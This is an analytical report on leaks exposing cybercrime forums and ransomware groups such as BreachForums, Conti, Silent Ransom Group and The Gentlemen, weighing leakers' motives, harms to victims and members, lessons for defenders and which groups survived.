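It is less certain that Breached stole the data. *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August* (Paganini, 2026) cites Ransomnews, which says someone copied the database on 11 August, when a new administrator was taking over, and not in a November hack. That would point to someone involved in the handover. Breached could still have published what that person supplied, in which case the rivalry would explain the publication but not the theft.

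Other leakers wanted money or attention. Someone offered the Verified data for $100,000, according to Binary Defense, and also claimed to have taken $150,000 in cryptocurrency. Verified's administrator said the forum's wallet had held no large amounts. The RaidForums data helped launch a competitor, Exposed, which put up a banner about the dump and hid the download link behind a 50-euro upgrade. Within three days, its membership rose from about 900 to more than 3,200. Its owner, who used the name Impotent, said the origin of the data was unknown. Some criminals suspected a leak from the police, who had seized RaidForums in 2022, but the records end in September 2020, so an older copy seems more likely.

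Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums Data Breach* dates the breach of the forum's member database to November 2022. A user called breached_db_person offered the data for sale the following July. A year after that, a hacker called emo published the whole database on Telegram, supposedly to help members find and fix holes in their own security. Revenge seems more likely, because emo had just been banned from the current BreachForums. If TechRadar's *Entire BreachForums database leaked online in major slam for online criminals* is right, the forum's founder, Pompompurin, whom members had trusted with their records, was an earlier seller.

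Only the January 2026 leak came with a stated moral motive. On 9 January, a website named after ShinyHunters, an extortion group that had run BreachForums since 2023, published the forum's member table with a long manifesto by "James". James claimed to have nurtured the young criminals behind the forum and to be destroying them because they had turned against France. The manifesto named several people, some apparently minors. James also claimed to be ageless and to have saved Edward Snowden, which makes the stated motive hard to trust.

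A personal feud is at least as plausible an explanation. Three weeks earlier, the same website had carried a message to "James", calling him a Frenchman and accusing him of misleading investigators. N/A suggested that James was a former member of ShinyHunters. Nobody has established who James is. An attack on former partners could be motivated by patriotism, revenge or a wish to mislead the police.

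N/A blamed carelessness for the leak. Hackread's *Database of 323,986 BreachForums Users Leaked as Admin Disputes Scope* reports N/A's explanation that staff restoring the forum in August 2025 had briefly left the member table in an unsecured folder, along with the cryptographic key they used to sign announcements, and that someone had downloaded them once. The dates support this, since the last member in the table registered on 11 August 2025, the day the previous version of the forum closed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BreachForums Database Leak Turns the Tables on Threat Actors*.

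But an open folder may not fully explain the leak. James also published what seems to be the password to the signing key, which an outsider would not necessarily have found with the key itself. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2025) Data Breach* counts 672,000 email addresses across all the forum's tables, including posts and private messages, so somebody probably had a much fuller copy than the one N/A described. Both facts make an insider more plausible but don't prove there was one.

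The Maza leaker's motive is unknown. Exploit, another Russian-language forum, reported a suspected intrusion the same week, and one of its members thought only intelligence services, or people who knew where the servers were, could have carried out such attacks. But an intelligence service can usually learn more by quietly reading a forum than by publishing its member list, unless it wants to make criminals distrust one another.

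### Whether forums survive

After the breaches of 2021, some criminals worried that the loss of trust would be bad for business, according to Krebs on Security. One Exploit user guessed that the attackers wanted this, because without forums, criminals would trust one another less, struggle to find partners and carry out fewer attacks. The Record's *Maza Cybercrime Forum Hacked, User Data Dumped Online* reported that several respected criminals were calling for an end to the "forum era", but criminals continued to use forums.

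Some forums have survived repeated leaks. Intruders stole the database of OGUsers, a forum for hijacked accounts, three times in two years. The first theft affected just over 100,000 users in May 2019, the second exposed 200,000 email addresses in April 2020, and the database stolen in April 2021 had 350,000 entries. These figures do not all count the same thing, but they suggest that members did not leave in large numbers. In 2016, a leak from Nulled exposed almost 600,000 usernames and thousands of private messages, but the user Hastalamuerte was still advertising a Telegram account on the forum four years later.

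The first BreachForums is a weaker example. It stayed open for four months after someone copied its database in November 2022, but the data went on sale only after the forum closed, so most members probably did not know about the copy. The forum closed in March 2023 because the FBI had arrested its founder.

Police seizures do more immediate damage than database leaks. They take the site offline, and arrests remove the people who know how to run it. But the business tends to return. After the seizure of RaidForums in 2022, its users moved to the newly founded BreachForums. After the BreachForums founder's arrest, ShinyHunters and a former administrator, Baphomet, reopened it. When police seized its domain again in May 2024, ShinyHunters got it back within hours. The FBI seizure of October 2025 had longer-lasting effects, and by June 2026 three rival camps were fighting over the succession.

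BreachForums has kept its name through several sets of owners, which is almost the opposite of a rebrand. Searchlight Cyber (2026) describes newcomers adopting the identity of better-known criminals to profit from their fame. In March 2026, ShinyHunters disowned every site then using the BreachForums name.

Of the dumps, the one James published is the most likely to have killed a forum. It may have weakened the forum, but an administrator's attempt to steal the members' money explains the collapse more directly. KELA says the dump badly damaged trust in the version of the forum run by N/A and another administrator, Indra, and encouraged suspicion that the FBI was secretly running the site. That version disappeared nine weeks after the dump, on 15 March 2026. In the meantime, a rival called HasanBroker claimed to have knocked it offline, and on 10 March N/A tried to take the members' money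 and disappear. When the forum reappeared under an administrator called Caine, its moderators worked out that Caine was N/A, resigned together and founded a replacement, PwnForums.

The dump may have helped a competitor. Breached claimed to have imported about 324,000 BreachForums users, almost exactly the number in James's table. In June it listed 321,243 users in all, so most of these were probably copied records rather than people who had chosen to join. HasanBroker, whom Breached had expelled in May, started another forum without importing users. At the end of that month it had 13 registered users, at least seven of them staff.

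Imported accounts make membership totals a poor measure of a forum's health, but groups' activity there is harder to fake. The Gentlemen, for example, announced its partnership with Breached in May 2026, four months after the BreachForums dump and about two weeks after its own chats leaked.

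## What publication does to members, victims and defenders

A group or forum can survive a leak that does lasting harm to some of its members. Publication also affects outsiders, including the organisations the group attacked and the clients whose data it stole.

### Putting names to aliases

Conti's leaked chats show what hundreds of people did, but almost always under aliases. In early March 2022, about a week after the first release, an anonymous Twitter account, @TrickBotLeaks, began publishing the names, photographs and identity documents of people who appeared in the logs. Twitter soon suspended the account, but other researchers continued the work, according to README. The chats showed which aliases were important, and the names came from other records. The photographs and documents probably came from elsewhere too, since the chats are text.

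Governments began naming members the following year. On 9 February 2023, the United States and Britain sanctioned seven Russians linked to TrickBot and Conti. One was Vitaly Kovalev, whom the US described as a senior TrickBot figure known as Bentley, according to the news site BleepingComputer. By the end of 2023, governments had charged or sanctioned more than a dozen members, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*.

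The leak may have led to these measures, which began less than a year later. The chats could have helped to establish what Bentley did. Krebs on Security (2023) cites Michael DeBolt of Intel 471, who said they showed Bentley overseeing the coders who kept TrickBot and Conti malware hidden from antivirus software. They also confirmed that Conti, TrickBot and Ryuk shared much of their leadership, which would help anyone trying to hold the same people responsible for all three. But none of this evidence connects Bentley to Kovalev.

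In May 2025 the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, said that Kovalev was stern, the leader of both TrickBot and Conti. BleepingComputer writes that the leaked conversations exposed this. The leaks can hardly have been enough on their own. They had been public for almost a year when the US sanctioned Kovalev as Bentley, and for more than three years when the BKA called him stern. The BKA's announcement followed a round of seizures in Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against malware networks. The seizures took 300 servers offline, according to heise online's *BKA names identity of the suspected boss of the Trickbot gang*. Data from those servers may have helped link Kovalev to stern.

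The EU sanctioned Kovalev on 13 July 2026. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) gives both Bentley and stern as his aliases, and its reasons for listing him do not mention a leak. In the chats, however, Bentley is a manager and stern is the "big boss". One man may have used both accounts, or one of the attributions may be wrong.

The chats' potential use is clearer in the case of mango, the manager who reported to stern on staff and wages. The EU had earlier sanctioned Mikhail Tsarev as one of the "key players" in the use of Conti and TrickBot, according to Agence Europe's *EU sanctions six people involved in cyber attacks*. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *EU Targets Hackers Linked to Major Global Cyber Operations*, reports that the EU's list includes mango among Tsarev's aliases. If so, mango's payroll reports are evidence of what Tsarev did, but other evidence was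 needed to identify mango as Tsarev. The EU has not said whether it used the payroll reports.

The people named have faced real but limited consequences. A sanctioned person cannot easily travel to the West or keep money there, and victims who pay his group risk breaking the law. But German police believe Kovalev lives in Russia, and in 2025 they were still asking the public where he was.

### The risk of naming the wrong person

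In 2025 someone calling himself GangExposed began publishing the personal data, photographs and videos of people he said had led Conti. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reports that he described himself as an independent investigator with no IT background. He told reporters that he enjoyed solving complex cases and wanted to rid society of at least some criminals. Computing's *Whistleblower unmasks ransomware leaders* adds that he claimed to have given up a $10 million American reward by publishing one name instead of reporting it, which, if true, is good evidence that he was not doing it for the money.

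GangExposed worked from records that other people had leaked or stolen. He was not a defector or, as far as anyone knows, an infiltrator. He claimed to have access to a Russian border control database that had reportedly sold for $250,000. Such a database could show, for example, that two suspects had repeatedly travelled together, which the chats alone could not.

GangExposed's best-supported identification is that of stern. IT Pro reports that he named stern as Kovalev and that German police later confirmed it. But the US had already called Kovalev a senior figure in 2023, which made Kovalev an obvious candidate, so the match is only modest evidence that GangExposed was right about people no government had named.

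GangExposed also named a man as professor, the manager who discussed with mango the hacking of a Bellingcat contributor. GangExposed himself says the man lives modestly and gets most of his income from a railway company and a bank, while another Conti leader owns a Ferrari and two Maybachs. The man's modest life could mean that he is a careful criminal or that GangExposed named an innocent person.

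Even a reliable investigator will make mistakes if he names enough people. If each identification has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten people named is innocent. Police can make the same mistake, but a suspect can challenge their evidence in court. Someone wrongly named by an anonymous account cannot easily sue whoever runs it or make thousands of strangers delete his photograph.

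Someone could also plant an error in the leaked files. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, warned README in March 2022 that nobody could tell whether the Conti chats had been edited or had material added. A leaker could make such changes to direct the police towards scapegoats and away from the real leaders. The consistency that Gray and colleagues found in the chats makes large-scale forgery unlikely, but their checks might not have caught a few altered lines about one person.

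### Silent Ransom Group and its victims

Silent Ransom Group, also called Luna Moth, steals data and threatens to publish it, but does not encrypt anything. BleepingComputer lists it among the groups that former Conti members joined or founded. In October 2026, someone published the group's internal chats on a specially made Tor site. The source may have been a member, an infiltrator or a thief, and gave no motive, so no public evidence supports calling the leak ideological.

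The messages run from August 2025 to September 2026 and mention about 50 organisations, most of them law firms. Martin describes how the gang tracked them as a company might track sales, from "chat" to "offer", "contract" and finally "gold". In one negotiation, somebody mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". The amounts listed for that victim rose in steps to a $6 million contract, and the victim was then marked "gold". The archive records roughly $200 million in settlements for the dozens of firms marked "gold".

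The number of victims is plausible, because Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Counsel*, a report by the security company Mandiant, had already found that the gang targeted dozens of American organisations between January and May 2026. The alleged total of $207 million is harder to check. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, attributes it to 27 law firms over six months, which would be an average of about $7.7 million each.

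At least one reported payment was larger than that. In June 2026, *$20 миллионов за три дня* (Antipov, 2026) relayed media reports that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges had paid the gang $20 million within three days. The firm confirmed only that an incident had occurred. *Advokatbyråer tvingas betala hundratals miljoner till hackare* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that hackers had received about $50 million from large international law firms that year by mid-August. That total is a quarter of the gang's figure and may include the $20 million.

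The difference could be payments that firms kept secret, since they were paying for secrecy. The archive also covers several weeks after Stenlund's article. But the members may have exaggerated to impress one another, or marked deals as finished before the money arrived. Chainalysis, which confirmed parts of the archive, would not vouch for the total. A total in the tens of millions of dollars seems well supported, and $200 million is possible but unproven.

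### Whether secrecy is still worth buying

Unlike victims of ordinary ransomware, who may pay to get their files back, Silent Ransom Group's victims still have their files and pay mainly for the gang's silence. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the leaked chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware, the negotiating firm that stopped paying Conti in 2022, argues that such payments offer little guarantee against later exposure.

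The gang may have kept its promise of silence until somebody else published its files. A victim whose secret is out will care little who revealed it, and future victims have to allow for the possibility that a gang that intends to keep its word may be unable to protect its own records.

In a hypothetical example, a law firm expects to lose $20 million in fees and legal costs if its clients learn of a theft. If paying the gang would reduce the chance of exposure from 100% to 10%, the gang's silence is worth up to $18 million to the firm. If the firm concludes from the leak that paying would still leave a 40% chance of exposure, that silence is worth at most $12 million, a third less. The same reasoning applies to every other gang that sells silence.

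The chats contain some evidence that victims are prepared to pay despite such doubts. One law firm's representative told the gang that the firm's executives had authorised $1 million but wanted proof that every copy of the data would be destroyed. The representative cited evidence that LockBit had failed to delete data belonging to victims who paid.

Coveware's payment figures do not yet show whether the leak affected payments, because they cover the third quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 September, just before the leak. The fourth-quarter figures will be the first that could show an effect. In the third-quarter cases, the average payment fell 45% from the second quarter to $1,025,278, while the median rose 167% to $400,000. These changes imply a second-quarter average of about $1.9 million and a median of about $150,000, so very large payments became rarer or smaller while typical ones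 grew. Nearly 80% of the third-quarter cases that involved only data theft ended without payment.

Coveware also has a commercial interest in alarming potential victims, because it sells incident response and its parent company, Veeam, sells backup software. It opens the report with a letter to senior partners at law firms, in which it openly uses what it calls "Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt". It forecasts that the gangs' campaign will affect most of the 100 law firms in a leading American ranking. Its statistics cover only victims that sought its help, who may differ from those that paid quietly on their own. Still, Coveware reports a slight rise in payment rates in the third quarter, which does not suit its argument, and says the rise was within the normal range.

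If gangs could charge less for keeping stolen data private, not every victim would benefit. Coveware expects some gangs to return to "simpler impact tactics" with more predictable results, which presumably means encrypting victims' systems again. A law firm with good backups might prefer that, but a hospital that cannot treat patients while its computers are down would not.

It is also too early to know how much income Silent Ransom Group itself has lost. On 12 November, Law360 Pulse's *Hacker Group Targeting Law Firms Returns With New Tricks* described a gang that had attacked law firms since at least 2023 and was now using a new method. That description fits Silent Ransom Group but could also fit another gang.

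### Clients, bystanders and recruits

A law firm that pays hackers for silence is often hiding the theft of other people's data. Stolen legal files can expose people far beyond the firm, according to OCCRP's *FBI Warns Cyber Extortion Group Is Targeting Law Firms*. Those people may need to know about the theft to watch for fraud, warn others or sue. The leak therefore harmed firms that had kept a breach quiet but may have helped their clients, at least where the firms had told them nothing.

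Victims can sue without an insider leak when a breach is already public. In June 2026 a proposed class action accused the law firm Fox Rothschild of failing to protect personal data in a breach the month before, according to Law360's *Fox Rothschild Sued Over Data Breach Tied To Ransom Group*. The three plaintiffs later dropped the case, Law360 reported in *Cyberattack Class Action Against Fox Rothschild Dropped*. People whose data was stolen in an undisclosed breach could not have started such a case.

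The archive could also damage organisations that never lost any data. It mixes records of real extortion with abandoned plans and boasting, so an organisation's appearance in it does not prove that the gang broke in, let alone that the organisation paid. But clients who find their law firm on a list of 50 names may not wait to find out whether it was breached. If the firm denies a breach, clients will find it hard to tell whether it is hiding one.

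Some of the people in the archive face risks more serious than embarrassment. Members discussed following senior lawyers and executives to learn their routines, and in one exchange suggested photographing a target's school-age child. Martin found no evidence that they carried out such plans. Publication could help these targets if the police or a journalist warns them, but it could also give their details to other criminals.

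The leak may do the most harm to the gang's low-level recruits, who earned least and knew least. These were "agents" hired in the United States to enter victims' offices, and American police can arrest them far more easily than they can arrest the leaders in Russia. A roster lists the agents by number and city, and describes one as a 17-year-old who was ready to work. The gang recruited them mostly through Telegram advertisements that looked like ordinary job listings, and its leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable. One member proposed explaining the full scheme only to people the gang trusted completely, so some agents may not have understood what they were doing.

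### What defenders learn

Defenders can learn from leaked chats which weaknesses a gang looks for. By mid-March 2022, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had updated its public advisory on Conti twice with material from the leak, according to README. The files contained internet addresses, payment addresses and other traces that companies could search for in their own systems. Conti was replacing its servers at the time, so some of these traces would soon have been out of date.

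Information about a gang's preferences stays useful for longer. On 24 February 2025, less than two weeks after the Black Basta files first appeared online, the security company VulnCheck published an analysis of the software flaws that members discussed. Mishcon de Reya's *Leaked ransomware chat logs offer unique insights into attack methodologies* (2025), a law firm's summary of that analysis, lists 62 flaws, 24 of them in Microsoft products. Judging by their catalogue numbers, 23 of the flaws date from 2022 or earlier, before the leaked chats begin in September 2023.

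VulnCheck found that Black Basta mostly favoured known flaws for which somebody had already published working attack code. This finding helps defenders because large companies have more flaws than their staff can fix at once, and they should start with the ones that criminals can exploit easily. The group also took up new flaws quickly, so a company that waited for its next scheduled update might have been too late.

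Installing updates promptly would not have stopped every attack. The group knew of at least three flaws before their official publication, perhaps through contacts with the people who found them. Members may also have discussed many flaws that they never used successfully. In the Brazilian attack that Kela traced through the chats, the group started with a stolen login, so a company could have fixed all 62 flaws and still been breached.

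The Silent Ransom Group chats seem to have added less to what defenders already knew. In *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*, Palmer (2026) reports Check Point's finding that two people worked together on a call, one posing as IT support and keeping the victim calm while the other operated the victim's computer remotely. Check Point qualified its conclusions with "if authentic". It advised companies to confirm unexpected IT requests through a separate, known channel and to limit which remote-access programs employees can install.

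Companies could have taken both precautions months earlier. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) had warned on 26 May that the gang posed as IT support by phone, by email and in person. The leak showed how the gang divided the work and coached its callers, which may make training more convincing. The same scripts could also help an imitator.

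It is hard to tell how many attacks the leaks prevented, because a company that fixes a flaw before a gang finds it has no incident to report and seldom knows whether the gang would have attacked. Leaks probably do help defenders, but the harm to a named victim is much easier to see.

### Leaked code in other hands

The Conti leak also gave other criminals free ransomware source code, the form of a program that people write and edit. A programmer who has it can change the ransom note, alter the code to avoid detection and produce a new version. In September 2022 someone published LockBit's builder, a tool that produces finished copies of the ransomware. A builder is more useful than source code to someone who cannot program.

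DragonForce, which mixes Conti and LockBit code, is a clear example of code reuse. Since the original developers can rebrand, much of the harm falls on other criminals' victims, who had nothing to do with the original group or its quarrels.

An attacker who uses leaked code can avoid giving operators a share of each ransom. The BlackCat affiliates who collected $1.2 million could have kept the operators' $240,000 share, but they would have had to run their own negotiation page and leak site. At the 10% that The Gentlemen charges, they would have saved only $120,000, and many attackers might be willing to pay that for the service.

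Free ransomware code is probably most valuable to people whom no ransomware service would accept, or who don't want to depend on one. Coveware attributes 6% of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 to "lone wolves", who work independently of the named groups. Some may use leaked ransomware, but others may only steal data, which requires none. As more gangs switch to only stealing data, old encryption code should matter less, unless leaks like Silent Ransom Group's push them back towards encryption.

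The extra harm from leaked ransomware code is the number of attacks that would not have happened without the leak. Counting the variants built from the code is much easier, but does not measure that harm on its own. Some of the attackers would otherwise have joined a ransomware service and hit the same victims with different software, while others might never have started. A single variant can also account for one attack or hundreds.

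Someone who obtains a gang's files can avoid much of this harm by choosing what to publish. Danylo had passed information to European police before 2022 and could have given them Conti's files too. Police could then have investigated the members, and CISA could have issued warnings, without anyone publishing the source code. If he had shared everything privately, victims' lawyers would not have seen the messages about the FSB that made paying Conti look illegal. But he could have published those messages and sent the code privately to antivirus companies, which had a use for it.

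## Which groups survived being exposed

A group counts as a survivor here if it was still attacking new victims under the same name six months after a leak. Most people who have exposed hacking groups published whatever they had, but the results varied widely. Conti, Black Basta and a smaller group called Yanluowang stopped operating within months of their leaks, or had already stopped. LockBit and The Gentlemen carried on, as Conti had after an earlier leak in 2021. By the six-month test, a group's condition before the leak seems to affect its survival more than the leak itself, though there are few cases.

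### Conti's manual, Yanluowang and LockBit

The only known defector to expose one of these criminal groups is m1Geelka, the affiliate who posted Conti's training manual in August 2021. He complained that he had received just $1,500 while others in the group made millions, and giving the files away on a forum full of potential recruits fits that motive. But the files showed how Conti's attackers worked, not who they were or where the money went, and three months later the group listed a record 95 victims. After Conti was gone, members of The Gentlemen referred to a Conti guide, apparently the same manual, as training material, according to SOCRadar's *Inside The Gentlemen Ransomware Leak* (2026).

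Yanluowang took its name from a ruler of the underworld in Chinese mythology, but its members wrote to one another in Russian. It was best known for breaking into Cisco, the network equipment maker, in 2022. Volkov, the access seller now serving 81 months in prison, was one of its suppliers. On 31 October 2022, a Twitter account called @yanluowangleaks began publishing the group's chats. Nobody has established who ran the account or why. Attacks under the Yanluowang name seem to have stopped.

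Yanluowang may have stopped for reasons other than the leak. The messages end in September, about a month before their release, so either the leaker had lost access or the members had already moved elsewhere. The group also had little to lose by giving up its name, since it was small and just over a year old. Trellix found connections to Conti, Babuk and HelloKitty in the chats, so members may have had other groups to join.

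LockBit was exposed in May 2025, when affiliates who opened its web panel found a message telling them not to commit crimes, signed "xoxo from Prague". A link led to a copy of the panel's database, with about 4,400 negotiation messages and the account details of 75 administrators and affiliates. The message is somewhat moral in content, but it reads like a joke. The same text had appeared a month earlier on the leak site of another group, Everest, which suggests that an outsider was attacking several groups.

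LockBit, which police had already weakened in 2024, declined further after the breach but kept operating. Ransom-ISAC records a LockBit attack on a South African municipality in December 2025. The group had partly recovered by the second quarter of 2026. *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (Palmer, 2026) cites figures from the security company ReliaQuest that put LockBit at between 100 and 150 incidents for that quarter.

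LockBit's recovery did not last. It listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and had left the top ten by the third, according to Check Point figures summarised in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of that quarter's 2,830 victims and the top two for about 25%, so the other eight averaged about 85 each, and LockBit must have had fewer. Researchers suggest that affiliates who left after the police operation had found new partners and did not want to return. That explains the 2026 decline better than the May 2025 breach does, especially since the group had grown again in between.

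### A leak from a Russian state contractor

The Vulkan files are the clearest ideological leak in this comparison, but they came from a Russian state contractor, NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software firm with military and intelligence customers. Days after the invasion of Ukraine, an anonymous source contacted the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, expressed anger about the war and later handed over thousands of pages of the firm's documents. In March 2023, a group of news organisations including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post reported that Vulkan had worked on systems for finding weaknesses in networks, controlling what people see online, and training hackers to disrupt railways and airports.

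The timing of the leak supports the source's stated motive, and so does the choice of recipient. The source took the files to journalists instead of to a criminal forum, where they might have sold, and the journalists spent months checking them and chose what to publish. Nobody has publicly named the source, but a current or former employee seems most likely. If so, this leak is better evidence than the Conti leak that the war could turn an insider against an employer.

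There is little public evidence of what became of Vulkan. A ransomware group that collapses stops naming victims on its leak site, but a contractor has no such site, and intelligence agencies do not announce when they drop a supplier. Exposure would also have affected Vulkan differently from Conti, which depended on Western victims being able to pay it lawfully. Vulkan's main customers were Russian government bodies, which would probably not have objected to its government links, though they may have objected to a supplier that could not keep their documents secret. Vulkan therefore cannot help settle whether an ideological leak breaks up an organisation.

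### The Gentlemen before the leak

The Gentlemen grew out of a dispute over money. Its founder, who used the names hastalamuerte and zeta88, had run a team of affiliates called ArmCorp for the ransomware service Qilin. SOCRadar reports that in July 2025 he accused Qilin on a criminal forum of withholding about $48,000. According to a Nord Security researcher quoted in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026), the founder lost the case, set up his own service and lured former colleagues to it by letting them keep 90% of the ransoms.

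The dispute was probably not his only reason for leaving. Someone had uploaded a sample of the new ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, five days before he made his complaint, so he must have been working on it while he was still with Qilin. He had the same kind of grievance as m1Geelka, but he used it to start a competitor, which pays better than a leak. (KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) treats hastalamuerte as a separate seller of access, but the forum records that Krebs found suggest otherwise.)

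Ransom-ISAC counted 40 victims of the new service in the last quarter of 2025 and more than 160 in the first quarter of 2026. By 13 May, the service accounted for 328 of the 3,349 ransomware victims that KELA had recorded that year, second only to Qilin. The leak therefore came while the service was growing, unlike the leaks of Conti's and Black Basta's chats.

### The sale and the hosting breach

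On 2 May 2026 the hosting company 4VPS disclosed the breach that The Gentlemen later blamed. The attackers had briefly redirected the company's web address to a phishing page and falsely announced that all its infrastructure had been destroyed. On 4 May KELA saw a user called XxHDSandwichxX offer The Gentlemen's chats for sale on Exploit, a Russian-language forum. Other accounts, which KELA suspects belonged to the same person, repeated the offer elsewhere the next day. The price was $10,000, about a twentieth of what one victim mentioned in the chats had paid the group.

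Ransom-ISAC dated the first offer to 5 May and wondered how the group had responded a day earlier. It suggested a warning, contact from the leaker or private circulation of the files, but zeta88 may simply have read the post on Exploit.

In a statement, the group confirmed that a leaked password was real and that the attacker had reached part of the chat system, but said that the control panel, the leak site and the ransomware were safe. "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on," it added, quoting a Russian proverb. It promised affiliates a new chat system, more storage by 9 May and ransomware that was harder to detect. The statement was partly bravado, but the new chat system was a real plan, since zeta88 had been complaining about the old one in April.

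The evidence for the hosting breach is circumstantial but fairly good. webhosting.today's *A ransomware group's backend was leaked because their hosting provider got hacked* (2026) calls the link researchers' working inference. KELA found 4VPS named in the chats as one of the group's hosting companies, and the group said part of its infrastructure was there. One of the seller's first samples, described by Check Point Research, was the server's password file, which normally only an administrator can read. The chats also include private conversations between several pairs of members. In Ransom-ISAC's copy, even zeta88 appears in only 18 of the 22 rooms, so one stolen chat account would probably not have given access to all of them.

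The timing fits either a hosting breach or an insider leak. The last message dates from 30 April, so somebody copied the chats between then and 4 May, a period that includes the 4VPS announcement. But in that last message zeta88 said he was going to delete the chat server, so a member who had been thinking of taking the files would have known to act soon. Zeta88's remark in February about "rats" getting in "again" also suggests he believed someone had betrayed the group before.

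4VPS says that client data stayed intact. Dark Web Informer, an account that tracks criminal infrastructure, reported an allegation that 4VPS was running off with its customers' money. If that was true, someone at the company could have taken the chats. An intruder who came in through the host is still the most likely source, but nobody has identified that person. The asking price suggests money was a motive, but the free release three days later means there may have been others.

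### What The Gentlemen did next

ReliaQuest ranked The Gentlemen as the most active ransomware group of the second quarter of 2026, with 300 incidents to Qilin's 289. The ranking is limited evidence that the group survived the leak, because more than a third of the quarter had already passed when the leak happened. KELA counted 328 victims by 13 May, and Ransom-ISAC counted about 160 in the first quarter. The difference is about 165 victims in the first six weeks of the second quarter, more than half of ReliaQuest's total for that quarter. The three sources count differently, so this estimate is rough, but the group may have slowed down in late May and June.

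If being exposed hurt The Gentlemen, the group soon recovered. Nord Security counted 383 attacks by the group in the third quarter, or about 4.2 a day, compared with 2.5 a day in KELA's figures for January to mid-May. Nord counted 363 attacks by Qilin, but Check Point puts Qilin slightly ahead of The Gentlemen. *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) also found that The Gentlemen's leak-site listings more than doubled from January to July. Some of the growth may be because The Gentlemen and Qilin now sometimes steal data without encrypting anything, which takes less time per victim.

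The monthly figures are less reliable. IntelFusions' *Qilin retakes the ransomware top spot from The Gentlemen* (2026) counts 94 victims of The Gentlemen in August, three months after the leak, compared with roughly 175 in July. The drop may not mean the group was collapsing, because it publishes names in large batches, including 41 on 1 July, and it posted on more days in August than in July. By Check Point's count, the group led the rankings in September.

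By mid-November, six months after the leak, the group was demanding a ransom from the chip maker Nvidia. *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026) reports that the group had started a countdown but shown no proof of a breach. The demand shows the group was still operating, but not that it could still break into a well-defended company.

The Gentlemen's arrangement with its affiliates probably helped it survive. According to KELA, affiliates put their own contact details in ransom notes and collect ransoms in their own wallets, and zeta88 receives 10%. Someone who broke into the chat server could read about ransom negotiations but could not easily interrupt them. SOCRadar adds that members sent sensitive passwords over the messenger Tox instead of the chat server, and that affiliates did not get the ransomware's source code. Affiliates also had little reason to leave, because few other services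 let them keep as much of each ransom.

The affiliate Azazel kept ransoms for himself despite the group's generous terms. Muncaster reports that the security company CloudSEK discovered his parallel leak site, Leakned, through two servers he had left exposed. He seems to have gained little. The group takes 10% of an ordinary ransom and, according to webhosting.today, only 3% when an affiliate has stolen data without encrypting anything. On a ransom of $190,000, he would have saved $19,000 or $5,700, and he had to run the site himself. Perhaps he wanted his own brand, as zeta88 had when he left Qilin. Azazel cost the group some commission, but his betrayal did not visibly reduce its attack rate.

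### The claimed hack of Clop

Clop steals data from many organisations at once, and hit more than 2,000 in a 2023 campaign. On 19 September 2026 its leak site displayed the branding of ShinyHunters, the extortion group that had run BreachForums. The intruder claimed to have Clop's source code, internal logs and the private keys to its Tor addresses, which would let someone else run sites at those addresses. The defacement shows that the intruder controlled the website, but *Hackers just hacked the hackers* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, noted two days later that nobody had confirmed how far the breach went.

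The stated motives were money and revenge. *Clop Ransomware Responds to ShinyHunters Amid Eight-Figure Demands* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the intruder wanted an eight-figure sum, with interest, and a public apology. *Cybercrime civil war brewing?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the attack as a response to Clop's threats of violence and doxxing, while *Les ShinyHunters s'attaquent à Cl0p* (Marchive, 2026) calls it late revenge for an episode the year before, and both could be true. Pogorelec notes that researchers have also asked whether a rival was using the ShinyHunters name.

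Clop regained enough control of its site to remove the demand for an apology and tell visitors that the contact details for ShinyHunters did not work. Nord recorded almost 100 attacks by Clop in the third quarter, but only eleven days of the quarter remained after the defacement, so the figure shows little about its effect. Kobie (2026) warns in *‘Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit’* that files Clop's past victims paid to keep private could become public.

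### The cases compared

| Case | Route of exposure | Motive | Condition before | After 3 months | After 6 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti manual, August 2021 | An affiliate | Stated: low pay. Well supported | Growing | Record month, 95 victims | Active, but unable to pay wages | Continued |
| Conti chats, February 2022 | An infiltrator | Stated: Ukraine. Well supported | Leader absent, wages unpaid | Closing | Closed | Broke up |
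| Yanluowang, October 2022 | Unknown | None established | Small; chats end in September | No known attacks | No known attacks | Ended; breakup or rebrand unclear |
| NTC Vulkan, March 2023 | Probably an employee, through journalists | Stated: Ukraine. Well supported | Working for the state | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| Black Basta, February 2025 | Unknown person with broad access | Stated: attacks on Russian banks. Unsupported | No new victims for a month | Inactive | Inactive | Broke up, unless it rebranded in secret |
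| LockBit, May 2025 | Probably an outside intruder | Stated: opposition to crime. Unsupported | Weakened by police | Fewer victims | New version released, attacks continuing | Continued |
| The Gentlemen, May 2026 | Probably through its host | Offered for sale; real motive unknown | Growing fast | 94 victims in August | Active | Continued |
| Clop, September 2026 | Claimed hack by a rival | Stated: money and revenge. Plausible | Active | Too early | Too early | Too early |
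| Silent Ransom Group, October 2026 | Unknown | None given | Large ransoms | Too early | Too early | Too early |

### What separates survivors from the rest

The Clop and Silent Ransom Group cases are too recent to judge, and Vulkan's fate is unknown. That leaves six exposures of five groups, since Conti appears twice. Three of the six came shortly before or after the group ended.

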